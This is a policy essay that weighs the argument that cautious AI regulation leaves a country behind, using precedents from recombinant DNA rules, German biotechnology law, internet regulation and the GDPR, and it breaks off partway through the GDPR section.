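# The "left behind" argument against AI regulation and its precedents

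## What the argument claims and how it can be tested

The left-behind argument is a common objection to cautious rules on new technology. When a government proposes to restrict or delay a technology until people understand its risks better, opponents answer that other countries will press ahead, and that the cautious country will fall behind and find it too late to catch up. Versions of the argument have appeared in disputes over gene-splicing in the 1970s, genetically modified crops in Europe from the late 1990s, and the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence.

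A precautionary rule restricts or delays a technology before anyone has proved its harms. People object to such rules on many grounds, including bad drafting, the cost of compliance and doubt that the danger exists. The left-behind argument is the narrower claim that a government should drop, weaken or postpone a rule because it will make the country or its firms fall behind others. People can later check whether that prediction came true.

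### The argument at full strength

The argument is strongest when a technology is useful nearly everywhere, as electricity was and as AI may be. A country that holds back loses some output each year it waits. Meanwhile, its rivals build firms, train workers and set technical standards, and their lead grows if the technology speeds up growth across the economy. When the country finally adopts the technology, it buys from its rivals on their terms. Its caution may not even have made it safer, since a cyberattack launched from a country without similar rules can still hit it.

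The US president's Council of Economic Advisers made this case for the United States in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026). Historians use "the Great Divergence" to describe how industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world, and the Council asked whether AI will cause a second one. It counted more than $470 billion of private AI investment in the United States between 2013 and 2024, against roughly $50 billion in the EU, and named deregulation as one of the foundations of American dominance.

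How much a country would lose by falling behind is far from settled. The forecasts the Council collected for the gain in US output over ten years range from about 1 percent to between 20 and 45 percent. The Council thought recent data already ruled out the lowest few forecasts, because AI-related investment added 1.3 percent to US output, at an annual rate, in the first half of 2025. That inference is weak because the figure measures spending on AI, not the gains from using it.

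Fear of falling behind can also lead to policies other than deregulation. In *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) warned that AI could widen the gaps between countries and called for strong policy action. The left-behind argument also depends on the claim that the rule in question is what holds the country back.

### Four questions

Four questions follow from this, and the argument needs a yes to each of them.

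1. **Was there a lag?** Somebody has to measure a gap between the cautious country and a comparable one. Timing matters here. The Council itself noted that much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from technology investments of the 1970s and 1980s, so a gap in output may take decades to show.
2. **Did the rule cause it?** Countries differ in income, schooling, finance and much else, and a lag that began before the rule, or that shows up equally in technologies the rule never touched, probably has another cause.
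3. **Did it last?** A country that reaches the same level three years late has lost three years of benefits. It has not missed the technology.
4. **Did it cost more than the harm avoided?** This is the hardest to answer, because a rule that prevented a disaster and a rule that guarded against nothing leave the same record: no disaster.

### Using, producing and power

People who warn of being left behind may mean any of three lags. A country lags in use when its firms, workers and public take up the technology later or less than others do. It lags in production when its own firms and laboratories do not invent or make the technology. It lags in power when its armed forces or its influence over other states suffers. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) reprinted with comments in *Noteworthy* (2025), combined all three in the single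 claim that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set world standards and reap "broad economic and military benefits".

Countries can use technology developed elsewhere, as most do with cars, medicines and software. The Council's investment figures concern the production of AI, so they do not show that a German hospital or a Spanish bank uses AI less than an American one. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* reports that two in three people use AI tools in some rich economies, while the share is close to 5 percent in many low-income countries. It attributes that gap to unequal readiness, including differences in connectivity and skills.

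Rules also affect these lags differently. A moratorium (a temporary halt) on laboratory research affects production first. A requirement to test products before sale affects their use, though it may not always reduce it. The Action Plan called slow adoption, especially in large organisations, the bottleneck for AI in the United States. It listed complex regulation and a lack of clear standards for governance and risk among the causes. If it was right about both, some rules slow adoption and others would speed it up.

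Claims about power have the least evidence behind them. The Action Plan told defence and intelligence agencies to keep comparing AI adoption in the security services of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS commented that the United States had no standing capacity to make such comparisons for emerging technology.

### Why a lag might last, and why it might close

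A first-mover advantage is a lasting benefit from adopting or producing a technology before others. It can come from network effects, where a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, so an early leader attracts new customers by being ahead. Producers also cut their costs and improve their products with practice. Skills and firms are slow to rebuild, so if a regulation leads researchers to emigrate and investors to put their money elsewhere, repealing it does not bring them back. These mechanisms mainly affect production. A country that only wants to use the technology risks less by adopting it late, provided someone will sell it.

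Latecomers have advantages too. They skip the expensive and faulty early versions, copy what worked, and learn from other people's accidents. Sometimes they leapfrog, as some countries did by going straight to mobile phones without finishing a landline network. Many people hope AI will allow similar leaps, though UNDP's essay on *The Next Great Divergence* also describes a serious risk of widening inequality.

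Long lags in adopting new technologies are normal, with or without a precautionary rule. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and that newer technologies arrived faster. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a later extension to 31 technologies in 139 countries, puts the average at 41 years and falling.

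Gaps in adoption between countries also tend to shrink. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries converged by about 4 percent a year within a typical technology, which would halve a gap in roughly 17 years. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. They also found that countries keep much the same rank from one technology to the next. A country that is usually slow to adopt probably has general reasons for it, and a rule on one product is unlikely to be the main one.

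*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) separates the date a technology arrives in a country from how intensively people then use it. The 2022 version applies this distinction to 25 major technologies in 139 countries and finds that rich and poor countries converged in arrival dates but diverged in intensity of use. Late arrival therefore seems to matter less than the left-behind argument implies, and persistently low use seems to matter more. On this evidence, a temporary rule that delays a technology is less worrying than one that permanently adds a cost to each use, because the second can keep use low.

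These studies are a limited guide to current disputes. They cover both rich and poor countries over two centuries, whereas the left-behind argument usually concerns rich economies over a few years. They also measure the use of technology and provide little evidence about who makes it.

### What a lag costs: an invented example

As an invented example, suppose that full adoption of a technology is worth 100 billion euros a year to a country, and that a rule delays adoption by one year, after which use jumps to the level it would have reached without the rule. The delay costs the country about 100 billion euros.

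Suppose also that the technology might cause a loss of 5 trillion euros, and that a year of study makes this less likely. The rule breaks even if the study cuts the chance by 2 percentage points, since 0.02 × 5 trillion is 100 billion. If the study cuts the chance from 4 percent to 1 percent, the rule saves 150 billion in expected losses and is worth having.

The delay could also reduce adoption permanently, if some firms never form and some users stay wary. If adoption settles 5 percent below its full level, the loss is 5 billion euros a year. At a discount rate of 4 percent (the yearly rate at which future euros count for less than present ones), that permanent loss is worth 5 ÷ 0.04 = 125 billion euros today, more than the cost of the full year's delay. If the shortfall instead shrinks by 4 percent a year, the average pace that Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found, the loss is half as large,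 at 5 ÷ (0.04 + 0.04) = 62.5 billion.

| What the rule does | Total cost (billion euros) | Cut in the chance of disaster needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| One-year delay, then full recovery | 100 | 2 points |
| One-year delay, 5% shortfall that closes by 4% a year | 162.5 | 3.25 points |
| One-year delay, permanent 5% shortfall | 225 | 4.5 points |

A small shortfall that never closes can cause a larger total loss than a complete but temporary stop, so the result depends heavily on whether a lag lasts. The arithmetic also treats a 2 percent chance of losing 5 trillion as equal to a certain loss of 100 billion. A government more averse to catastrophe would accept the same loss for a smaller reduction in risk. In real disputes, nobody knows the probabilities to within a few percentage points, so each side can usually choose estimates that support its position.

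### When waiting pays

In the example, a year of waiting reduces the risk, but whether a real delay does so depends on what people learn in the meantime. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) is the classic treatment, and it considers the development of natural land. A society that preserves a valley this year can still build on it next year, but it cannot get the valley back after building. Keeping the choice open therefore has a value of its own, which economists call quasi-option value. The OECD, an association of mostly rich economies, defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

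The result depends on how people learn about the consequences. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that in Arrow and Fisher's set-up this information arrives with time, whether or not anyone builds. If people can learn only by using the technology, they learn nothing by waiting. This makes the case for waiting stronger for one country than for the whole world, because a country that holds back while others go ahead can learn from what happens to them.

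Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built a model of the same problem for a technology like generative AI. Every sector of an economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. With some probability the new technology will turn out to have disastrous uses, and sectors that have adopted it may then be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, society grows more confident that none is coming. When the possible damage exceeds the benefit, sector *i* should adopt only once

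$$\alpha Q_N - Q_O \;>\; \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(\delta_i-\alpha)\,Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right].$$

The left side is today's gain, which is output with the new technology (quality $Q_N$, suitability $\alpha$) minus output with the old one (quality $Q_O$). The right side is the expected loss. The risk at each moment is $\mu$, society's belief that a disaster is coming, times $\lambda$, the rate at which it would arrive, and $\eta$ is the chance of being unable to switch back. The bracket is the loss from being stuck with the new technology forever, which is the old technology's output plus the damage $\delta_i$, minus what the new technology still produces. The discount rate is $\rho$, and $g_O$ and $g_N$ are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

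It follows that adoption should be gradual, starting in the least dangerous sectors. It also follows that, if potential damage is large, a faster-growing technology should spread *more slowly* beyond some date. As $g_N$ rises towards $\rho$, the last denominator shrinks and the permanent damage grows sharply, while the loss from a short delay is small compared with the enormous value of the future. In the paper's illustration, with a 4 percent discount rate and a 20 percent initial chance of disaster, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 percent.

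This contradicts the intuition that more powerful technologies should be adopted faster. But the result depends on the model's assumptions. The illustration starts with the new technology no better than the old, so waiting early on sacrifices almost nothing. When damages are smaller than the benefits, faster growth justifies faster adoption instead. Learning in the model also does not depend on use, the same condition as in Arrow and Fisher.

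Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, dropped that last assumption and let society learn both by scaling a technology up and by waiting. They proved that the regulator's best safeguard against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a firm may scale up in each period and is revised by the regulator as evidence comes in. It works even when the firm knows more than the regulator and cares less about harm. A firm that chooses to go slower than the cap does so to keep the option of stopping, which also benefits society. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) they had already stressed that stopping late may not help, because people who have learnt to build a bomb will always know how. But in June 2026 they judged that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments had been premature, because people had learnt a great deal from continued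 scaling.

In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans compared policies for two rival technological paths and found that making firms liable for harm afterwards works better in many cases than restricting them beforehand. But liability is poorly suited to the irreversible harms above, because a firm cannot pay for a loss larger than everything it owns.

Neither Acemoglu and Lensman nor Koh and Sanguanmoo include a second country in their models, and a defender of the left-behind argument can fairly object that the argument is about competition with a rival. A rival makes waiting more harmful if its lead lasts. But the country that waits can also learn from the rival's experience with the technology, while the rival bears the risks of going first.

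### "Too late" in both directions

The left-behind argument claims that waiting makes it impossible to catch up. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made the reverse claim, that waiting makes a technology harder to control. Early in a technology's life, society can still control it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the dilemma, attributes this difficulty to the groups that have by then gathered around the technology and have an interest in its survival.

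A government that declines to regulate for fear of missing out on the technology may lose its chance to regulate. *Radical Optionality* describes the same dilemma for AI, where acting early risks stifling innovation or locking in bad rules, but acting late may be too late. The danger of bad early rules is real. According to The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), when steam trains were new, the authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the boilers, which exploded.

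According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge also thought that competition between firms or nations makes control harder. Rivals compete to go furthest down one path, and nobody considers the alternatives. He described a related trap in energy planning, the "hedging circle". Planners who fear a shortage build more power stations than they need, consumers use more power because it is plentiful, and the growth in demand then seems to prove the planners right. Fear of falling behind could work the same way, with each country speeding up because it expects the others to.

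He advised preferring decisions with a low "control cost", meaning that mistakes are easy to correct. This favours small units, short lead times and several options pursued at once. He had power stations and tower blocks in mind, but the same test applies to rules, which can also be mistakes. A moratorium with an end date is easy to undo, but it may be very hard to reverse a rule that drives out an industry, or a decision to let a technology spread until hospitals, schools and armies cannot work without it.

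## Rules on gene-splicing in the United States and Germany, 1976–1993

Recombinant DNA technology, or gene-splicing, joins DNA from different organisms and puts the result into a living cell, which copies it as the cell multiplies. A bacterium given the human insulin gene can make human insulin, the hormone that many diabetics lack.

Scientists in the field were the first to ask for limits on gene-splicing. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, described a plan to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that the biologist Robert Pollack urged Berg to stop the experiment because it might spread a cancer-causing gene, and Mertz dropped it. In July 1974 Berg and several colleagues published a letter calling for a voluntary moratorium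 on experiments that gave bacteria new antibiotic resistance and on experiments that linked DNA from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that multiply inside bacteria.

### From moratorium to guidelines in the United States

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and voted to replace the moratorium with containment rules that required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, issued guidelines based on this principle in the summer of 1976, with four levels of laboratory security, P1 to P4. The guidelines bound only researchers who took federal money, though companies generally followed them.

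Some local politicians wanted stricter rules. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, gene-splicing work at the P3 containment level stopped while a review board of eight citizens studied the risks. In February 1977 the city council let the work resume under standards that, according to Time's *Doomsday*, were only slightly stricter than the NIH's.

Congress considered several bills the same year. One, sponsored by Senator Edward Kennedy, would have set up a federal commission to license and inspect research facilities, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Supporters of a national law pointed out that privately funded scientists could ignore the NIH guidelines, as The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reported in 1978. Federally funded scientists did not always obey them either. In early 1977, a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco,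 cloned the rat insulin gene in a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified, and it kept studying the clones for weeks after learning of the breach. Even so, Congress was divided and passed none of the bills.

### Who warned about foreign rivals

Much of the opposition to the bills concerned freedom and red tape. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* reports that Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, feared that conflicting local restrictions and inflexible national laws would stifle research. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* says that James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, came to regret supporting the moratorium and campaigned against any legislation. One witness told a congressional hearing that even an outright American ban would probably not end the research elsewhere. This resembles the left-behind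 argument but is weaker, because it claims only that a ban would be futile, not that it would put the country at a disadvantage.

The economic version of the argument was explicit by 1984, when the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), an agency that advised Congress, compared American biotechnology with that of five rival countries. In a chapter on *Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation*, OTA predicted that the countries with the fewest restrictions and uncertainties "will have a competitive advantage". It also reported that production was moving abroad because of a rule unrelated to gene-splicing. American law forbade the export of drugs that the Food and Drug Administration had not approved, so several large companies had built factories in other countries, and OTA listed "lost employment opportunities for U.S. workers" as one result.

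### Why the NIH relaxed its rules

The NIH began to loosen the guidelines substantially at the end of 1978, and historians disagree about why. Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, argues that governments, corporations, scientists and other interest groups settled the issue by exerting influence, "not through the resolution of technical problems". Her earlier book, *Molecular Politics*, has a chapter on the "dismantling" of the NIH controls in 1979. Yi likewise thinks growing political support for deregulation and for private ownership of research contributed.

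The other explanation is that the danger was smaller than people had feared. OTA reported that formal risk studies had lowered estimates of the danger, that nobody had found any harm to health or the environment, and that most experts now thought the early warnings "drastically overstated". Biologists had also discovered introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt the genes of higher organisms. Bacteria lack the machinery to process them, so a natural animal gene was unlikely to work properly inside a bacterium.

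Both explanations predict that countries would relax their rules at around the same time, as they did, so the timing does little to show which is right. The rules that governments kept are better evidence. In 1984 most of the six countries still generally prohibited the deliberate release of modified organisms into the environment, the issue behind the later European dispute over crops. The United States required NIH approval for such releases. Companies already hoped to sell engineered microbes to farmers, so if commercial pressure had been the only cause, these controls should have been weakening too. The evidence on safety therefore probably mattered a good deal, while commercial pressure affected how quickly regulators acted on it. This inference is not conclusive, because farm products were further from the market than drugs and fewer companies were pushing for them.

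### What the guidelines cost

In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the bioethicist LeRoy Walters estimated that Asilomar and the NIH's advisory committee for gene-splicing had set research back by two or three years at most. Walters was hardly neutral, having served three terms on the committee, but he did criticise the first guidelines for having no clear procedure for revising them, so that any proposed change could look like an attempt to break the rules. By early 1979 even Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who had been one of the first to call for caution, worried that the rules were being relaxed too slowly.

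The revised guidelines of January 1979 fixed this by including procedures for their own continual revision, as Singer explained to Yanow (1979) in *Interview with Dr. Maxine F. Singer*. This comes close to the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend. The first guidelines also had a defect that Koh and Sanguanmoo's theory would predict. Fredrickson wrote in his preface that the Asilomar rules limited experiments so severely that they "hobbled" the effort to find out how large the risks were.

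In the race to make human insulin, the rules required researchers who wanted to clone the natural human gene to use a P4 laboratory. Biogen, a company associated with the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert, worked in one in Britain. This is a rare case of gene-splicing research moving abroad because of the rules, though Biogen moved the work because it needed a more secure laboratory, not because it wanted looser rules.

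Genentech, a Californian start-up, arranged for chemists to build an insulin gene from scratch, which freed its scientists from rules written to guard against unknown fragments of animal and viral DNA. Arthur Riggs, who helped lead the chemists, later recalled that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". The synthetic gene worked in September 1978, and the drug company Eli Lilly then signed a contract with Genentech. Regulators in the United States and Britain approved the insulin in 1982.

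The American guidelines delayed some research, but the United States did not fall behind other countries. One reason is that other industrial countries adopted similar guidelines, mostly based on the American ones, and relaxed them at about the same time, so their researchers faced similar delays. In hindsight, a delay of two or three years may seem excessive, since the guidelines may have prevented no harm. But nobody could have known that in 1975, and Walters considered the caution prudent given what people knew then.

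### Germany: a factory blocked for want of a law

West Germany's gene-splicing rules in the 1980s were also guidelines, and OTA thought them slightly stricter than those of Britain and France. The public argument was much fiercer than in the United States. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (Brandt, 2025) traces this to the 1960s, when American scientists' talk of improving the human race reminded German critics of Nazi eugenics. By the 1980s, gene-splicing had become part of the same public debate as cloning, embryo research and in-vitro fertilisation, which annoyed molecular biologists who saw engineered bacteria as a separate matter.

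Hoechst, a large chemical and pharmaceutical company, planned to make human insulin in Frankfurt in three stages. Bacteria would produce the raw material, a second plant would extract proinsulin from it, and a third would turn the proinsulin into insulin. Environmental groups held up the $40 million project by challenging its permits. The state authorities also withdrew permission for the second stage shortly after granting it. The Scientist's *Biotech Plant Draws Fire in Germany* quotes Hoechst's chairman, Wolfgang Hilger, calling the withdrawal "terrifying" and "ridiculous".

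Germany had no binding rules for factories that used gene technology, a legal gap that the opponents could exploit. According to a Bundestag paper, the local authorities lacked the expertise to judge biological safety. They referred such questions to a federal commission, which came to act as the highest authority although nobody had defined its powers. In November 1989 an administrative court in the state of Hesse ordered Hoechst to stop building a gene-technology plant. It ruled that such plants "may not be constructed and operated" until parliament specifically allowed gene technology, as translated in the Los Angeles Times article *W. German Gene Plant Blocked*.

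Parliament passed the Gene Technology Act in June 1990, partly in response to the Hoechst dispute. The Act required notification or official consent for all work with genetically modified organisms. It burdened laboratories, but it also supplied the permission that the court had found missing. Hoechst's plant began production in the late 1990s, about sixteen years after regulators had approved Lilly's insulin.

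By then the Act had become part of a wider debate about whether Germany was still a good place for industry. AICGS (2011), an American research institute that studies Germany, called the sector "a test case of the impact of government regulation" on economic success. It said that the 1990 Act stunted a young industry, that several chemical manufacturers moved their biotechnology research abroad and that thousands of entrepreneurs left. India Environment Portal's *Those were the days* also reported that firms such as Hoechst were moving some operations to friendlier countries. The government responded to the economic damage, and parliament loosened the Act in 1993.

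### Law, courts or finance?

Germany began to lag in producing biotechnology long before 1990. In the summary of its 1984 study, *Commercial Biotechnology*, OTA found that European countries were moving more slowly than the United States or Japan. It gave two reasons: large European companies had hesitated to invest, and European laws and habits discouraged venture capital, or investment in risky new firms.

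Biotechnology had much more financing in the United States than in West Germany. Investors had funded more than 100 new American biotechnology firms since 1976, and 23 of them raised about $450 million between March and July 1983. Few such firms existed anywhere else. In West Germany, established companies did nearly all the work, and they had slight shortages of molecular biologists and immunologists. Dolata (1994), in *Internationales Innovationsmanagement*, also credits the new American firms with the decisive push from the mid-1970s.

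In its *Framework for Analysis*, OTA sorted ten influences on national success by importance. Finance, public research funding and trained staff came first, while safety regulation was of moderate importance. OTA relied on judgement rather than statistics because only a handful of products had reached the market. But its country comparisons allow a rough check on whether strict rules went with a weak industry.

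| Country | Gene-splicing guidelines | Approval of new drugs | Commercial position in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Least strict | Stricter than all but Japan | Leader |
| Japan | Strictest | Strictest | Likely main rival |
| West Germany | Slightly stricter than Britain and France | Easier than in the US | Behind the US and Japan |
| Britain | About the same as France | Fastest | Behind the US and Japan |
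| France | About the same as Britain | Easier than in the US | Behind the US and Japan |
| Switzerland | Least strict after the US | Least strict | Behind the US and Japan |

Switzerland had looser guidelines than Japan but was not ahead of it, so the guidelines alone did not determine how countries ranked. OTA also thought that drug approval affected companies more than the gene-splicing guidelines did, and American companies faced tougher approval rules than German ones. The United States led and had the loosest guidelines, which gives the left-behind argument some support, but a comparison of six countries is too small to separate the effect of the guidelines from that of the American lead in money and science.

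OTA made its comparison before the worst of the German dispute and ranked public perception among the least important influences, which proved badly wrong for Germany. The Act cannot have started the decline, though AICGS may be right that it made things worse. In 1981, nine years before the Act, Hoechst made a research agreement with Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, when many companies were paying American universities for early access to the technology. In 1989, the year before the Act, the Los Angeles Times reported that public opposition and slow licensing had discouraged most firms from genetic research and production in West Germany.

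The court's ban on building without a law lasted less than eight months, but the plant then took most of another decade to open. Licensing under the Act, local hostility and Hoechst's own investment decisions could each explain part of that time. Most plausibly, weak venture finance and hesitant large companies put Germany behind, and legal uncertainty followed by heavy procedures kept it there for longer. For Hoechst, at least, an earlier law might have been better than none, because its opponents won in court on the ground that parliament had not acted.

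Germany's lag in production lasted well into the 1990s, and Eisner reported in *Report Cites Threats To U.S. Leadership In Biotechnology* that a later OTA study still had the United States ahead. But the Hesse ruling applied to factories, so it did not stop German patients from using insulin made elsewhere, and OTA noted that most early biotechnology products replaced existing medicines.

Germany does worse than the United States on the fourth question. The NIH imposed its strictest rules when scientists knew least and relaxed them as evidence accumulated. Germany's strictest measures came between 1989 and 1993, after a decade of experience had shown that work with standard laboratory bacteria was fairly safe. They probably prevented little physical harm, and Germany lost investment because of them. Many opponents feared the genetic manipulation of human beings, which stopping an insulin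 factory did nothing to prevent.

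## Light rules for the internet since 1994

In December 1993, the EU's national leaders asked a group of prominent people how Europe should prepare for computer networks. Martin Bangemann, a member of the European Commission, chaired the group. Most of its 19 other members ran companies, including Siemens, Philips, Olivetti and IBM Europe. The European Commission published the group's answer, the "Bangemann report", in *Europe and the global information society* (1994).

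The group's report states the left-behind argument unusually fully. It predicted that the first countries to enter the "information society" would set the agenda for the rest, and that those that hesitated could face "disastrous declines in investment and a squeeze on jobs" in less than ten years. European companies would move away, and many of the benefits would arrive "late, or never". When the EU adopted an action plan later that year, Bangemann added that the countries that adapted soonest would set technical standards for the others, according to CORDIS's *New action plan for global information society*.

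### Two early plans

The group mainly wanted governments to drop the rules that protected national telephone monopolies. Those rules were not precautionary, because they protected the companies' position rather than public safety. The group wanted more law on privacy and asked for common European protection of personal data, because it expected people to avoid the new services if they did not trust them. It also cited GSM, the digital mobile phone standard, as a model of how rivals could build a market by agreeing on common specifications.

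Europe was already behind in some ways. The United States had 34 personal computers for every 100 people, against 10 in Europe and 22 in Britain. Cable television reached more than 60 percent of American homes and about 25 percent of European ones. France was an exception, with six million Minitel terminals (small screens connected to the telephone network) that offered about 15,000 services. The EU adopted its first data protection law in 1995, so that law cannot have caused the shortage of computers, although several member states already had national laws.

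In July 1997 the Clinton White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. The administration expected internet commerce to reach tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century if governments held back. The framework called for the private sector to lead and for governments to avoid "undue restrictions", keep any necessary rules simple, respect the internet's decentralised nature and agree on common principles worldwide. The administration thought the technology moved so fast that regulations would probably be out of date "by the time they are finally enacted". Clinton ordered federal agencies to follow these principles (*Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents*, 1997).

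The administration still wanted laws on contracts, copyright and fraud. On privacy, it agreed with Bangemann's group that people would not do business on a network they distrusted, but it wanted companies to regulate themselves, while the group wanted legislation. If self-regulation failed, the administration promised, "we will reevaluate this policy". It thought children's data needed attention sooner.

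### Why the United States did not pass a general privacy law

In 1998 Congress passed a law requiring websites to get a parent's consent before collecting information from children under 13. For everyone else it relied on self-regulation, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, checked with surveys. The FTC looked at whether sites told visitors what they collected, gave them a choice about its use, let them see their own data and kept it secure. The Congressional Research Service's *Online Privacy Protection* says the FTC found in July 1999 that the vast majority of surveyed sites collected personal information and that these fair practices were not widespread.

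By May 2000, only 20 percent of the busiest commercial sites followed all four practices, according to an FTC statement (2000). In *Privacy Online* (2000), issued by a 3–2 vote, the FTC concluded that self-regulation was not enough and asked Congress for a law.

*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* called the report "embarrassingly flawed" and objected that his colleagues had not weighed the costs of a law against its benefits. *Capitol Comment 285*, from the American campaign group FreedomWorks, accused them of disregarding what companies were already doing. Congress passed no general law, and in October 2001 the FTC's new chairman, Timothy Muris, said he preferred stronger enforcement of existing laws to new ones.

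These objections closely resemble the left-behind argument, but Swindle's complaint concerned cost and lost growth at home, not foreign competition. The United States already led the industry, so it had no obvious rival to fall behind.

Warnings about rivals became prominent later, and *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (Bradford, 2024) collects many of them. In a 2012 hearing on privacy, Representative Marsha Blackburn warned that innovation would stall under the "European privacy model". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators that strict rules on technologies such as facial recognition could give Chinese companies an advantage. In 2022 Google said that a proposed competition law risked "ceding America's technology leadership". Facebook and Google were by then among the largest companies in the world and were using the argument to defend a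 lead, while Bangemann's group had used it to urge Europe to seize an opportunity.

### Did permissive law create Silicon Valley?

Many people credit light regulation for these companies' success. In early 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told the EU that its digital rules had made it "late to the race" in AI (The Regulatory Review, *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?*, 2025). Chander (2014) gives the most developed legal version of the claim in *How Law Made Silicon Valley*, arguing that American lawmakers and judges deliberately reduced the risks facing internet companies while their European and Asian counterparts did not. He acknowledges research funding from Google.

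His argument starts with a problem for any site where users post material. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a defamatory message on one of its bulletin boards. Prodigy had advertised that it edited its boards, so the court treated it as a publisher. The ruling gave sites a reason not to remove anything. Congress reversed the result in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which says that online services are not the publishers of what other people post. In 1997 an appeals court extended the protection to services that had been told about a harmful message and left it up.

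Section 230 did not cover copyright. Damages for infringement could reach $150,000 for each work copied, enough to bankrupt a site with millions of users. A 1998 law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, therefore protected sites that banned repeat offenders and removed material when the copyright owner complained.

Chander imagines investors in 2005 deciding whether to put a hundred million dollars into a popular start-up that loses money. If the start-up were liable for everything its users posted, a single lawsuit could destroy the investment. American law removed most of that risk at the stage when young companies most often fail. Weak privacy law then let the survivors experiment freely with personal data and earn money from targeted advertisements.

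He contrasts this with Japan, where Google and Yahoo worried that copyright law made search engines illegal and put their search servers in other countries. Facebook told investors in 2012 that its risk of being sued over its users' actions was greater in some jurisdictions outside the United States.

This account is convincing for companies built on other people's posts, such as YouTube and Facebook. It is less convincing as a general case for light rules, because American law was not always permissive. Copyright suits brought down Napster, Grokster, Aimster and MP3.com, yet the United States kept its lead. Much of Chander's evidence also concerns copyright, which protects existing owners and is not a precautionary rule. His claim about privacy is closest to the present dispute, but it rests mainly on reasoning about how the advertising business works, and he offers no comparison that isolates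 the effect of privacy law.

European law was also closer to American law than the contrast suggests. Under the EU's Electronic Commerce Directive of 2000, a company that hosts illegal material is liable for it only if it knows about the material and fails to act. That is stricter than Section 230 but close to the American rule on copyright.

### Bradford's alternative

Bradford reports that European companies account for less than 4 percent of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, against 73 percent for American ones. But she attributes this gap mainly to four causes other than regulation.

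- **A fragmented market.** The EU has 24 official languages and 27 national legal systems, so a company that succeeds in Portugal must adapt its product again and again to grow. An American company starts with a single market of more than 300 million people.
- **Weak capital markets.** European start-ups find it harder to raise the large sums they need in order to expand.
- **Harsh bankruptcy law.** Founders who expect severe consequences if they fail take fewer risks.
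- **Migration policy.** The United States has attracted foreign engineers and founders, and the EU has no comparable policy for doing so.

The order of events supports Bradford. Most of the EU rules she lists date from 2016 to 2022, long after the founding of Amazon (1994), Google (1998) and Facebook (2004). The same weaknesses appear outside the digital economy. In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment found that scarce venture capital was holding back European biotechnology, which digital rules did not affect. Bangemann's group complained of a fragmented approach and of the many languages that divided the European market for entertainment. A cause that predates the rules and affects other industries is a better explanation than the rules.

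One weakness in Bradford's argument is that fragmentation is partly a regulatory burden for a start-up that must follow 27 different national laws. The remedy, however, is a common European rule, which the Bangemann group wanted for privacy. When the EU was finalising its new data protection law in 2015, the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU welcomed the harmonised rules but complained that they would reduce jobs and investment.

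China also had light rules and large internet companies, and Bradford notes that this has encouraged the belief that the two go together. But China blocked Google and Facebook, so its companies grew without facing the strongest competition. Neither Chander nor Bradford can measure how much each cause contributed, because the United States, Europe and China differ in too many ways. Liability law probably helped American platforms a good deal, but market size, finance and talent probably mattered more for the industry as a whole.

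Europe also fell behind in producing internet services, and that gap lasted. The lag in use that worried Bangemann's group closed as Europeans took up the services that American companies built. By the early 2020s, about nine in ten people used the internet on both sides of the Atlantic.

### What the GDPR cost

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a better test because it took effect on a known date, in May 2018. It requires any organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU to have a legal basis for doing so, such as consent. People can ask to see or delete their data, and fines can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

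Bradford cites estimates that the 500 largest American companies had spent about $7.8 billion on compliance by May 2018, an average of about $16 million each. Costs like these fall hardest on small firms, because much of the legal and engineering work does not shrink with the size of the company.

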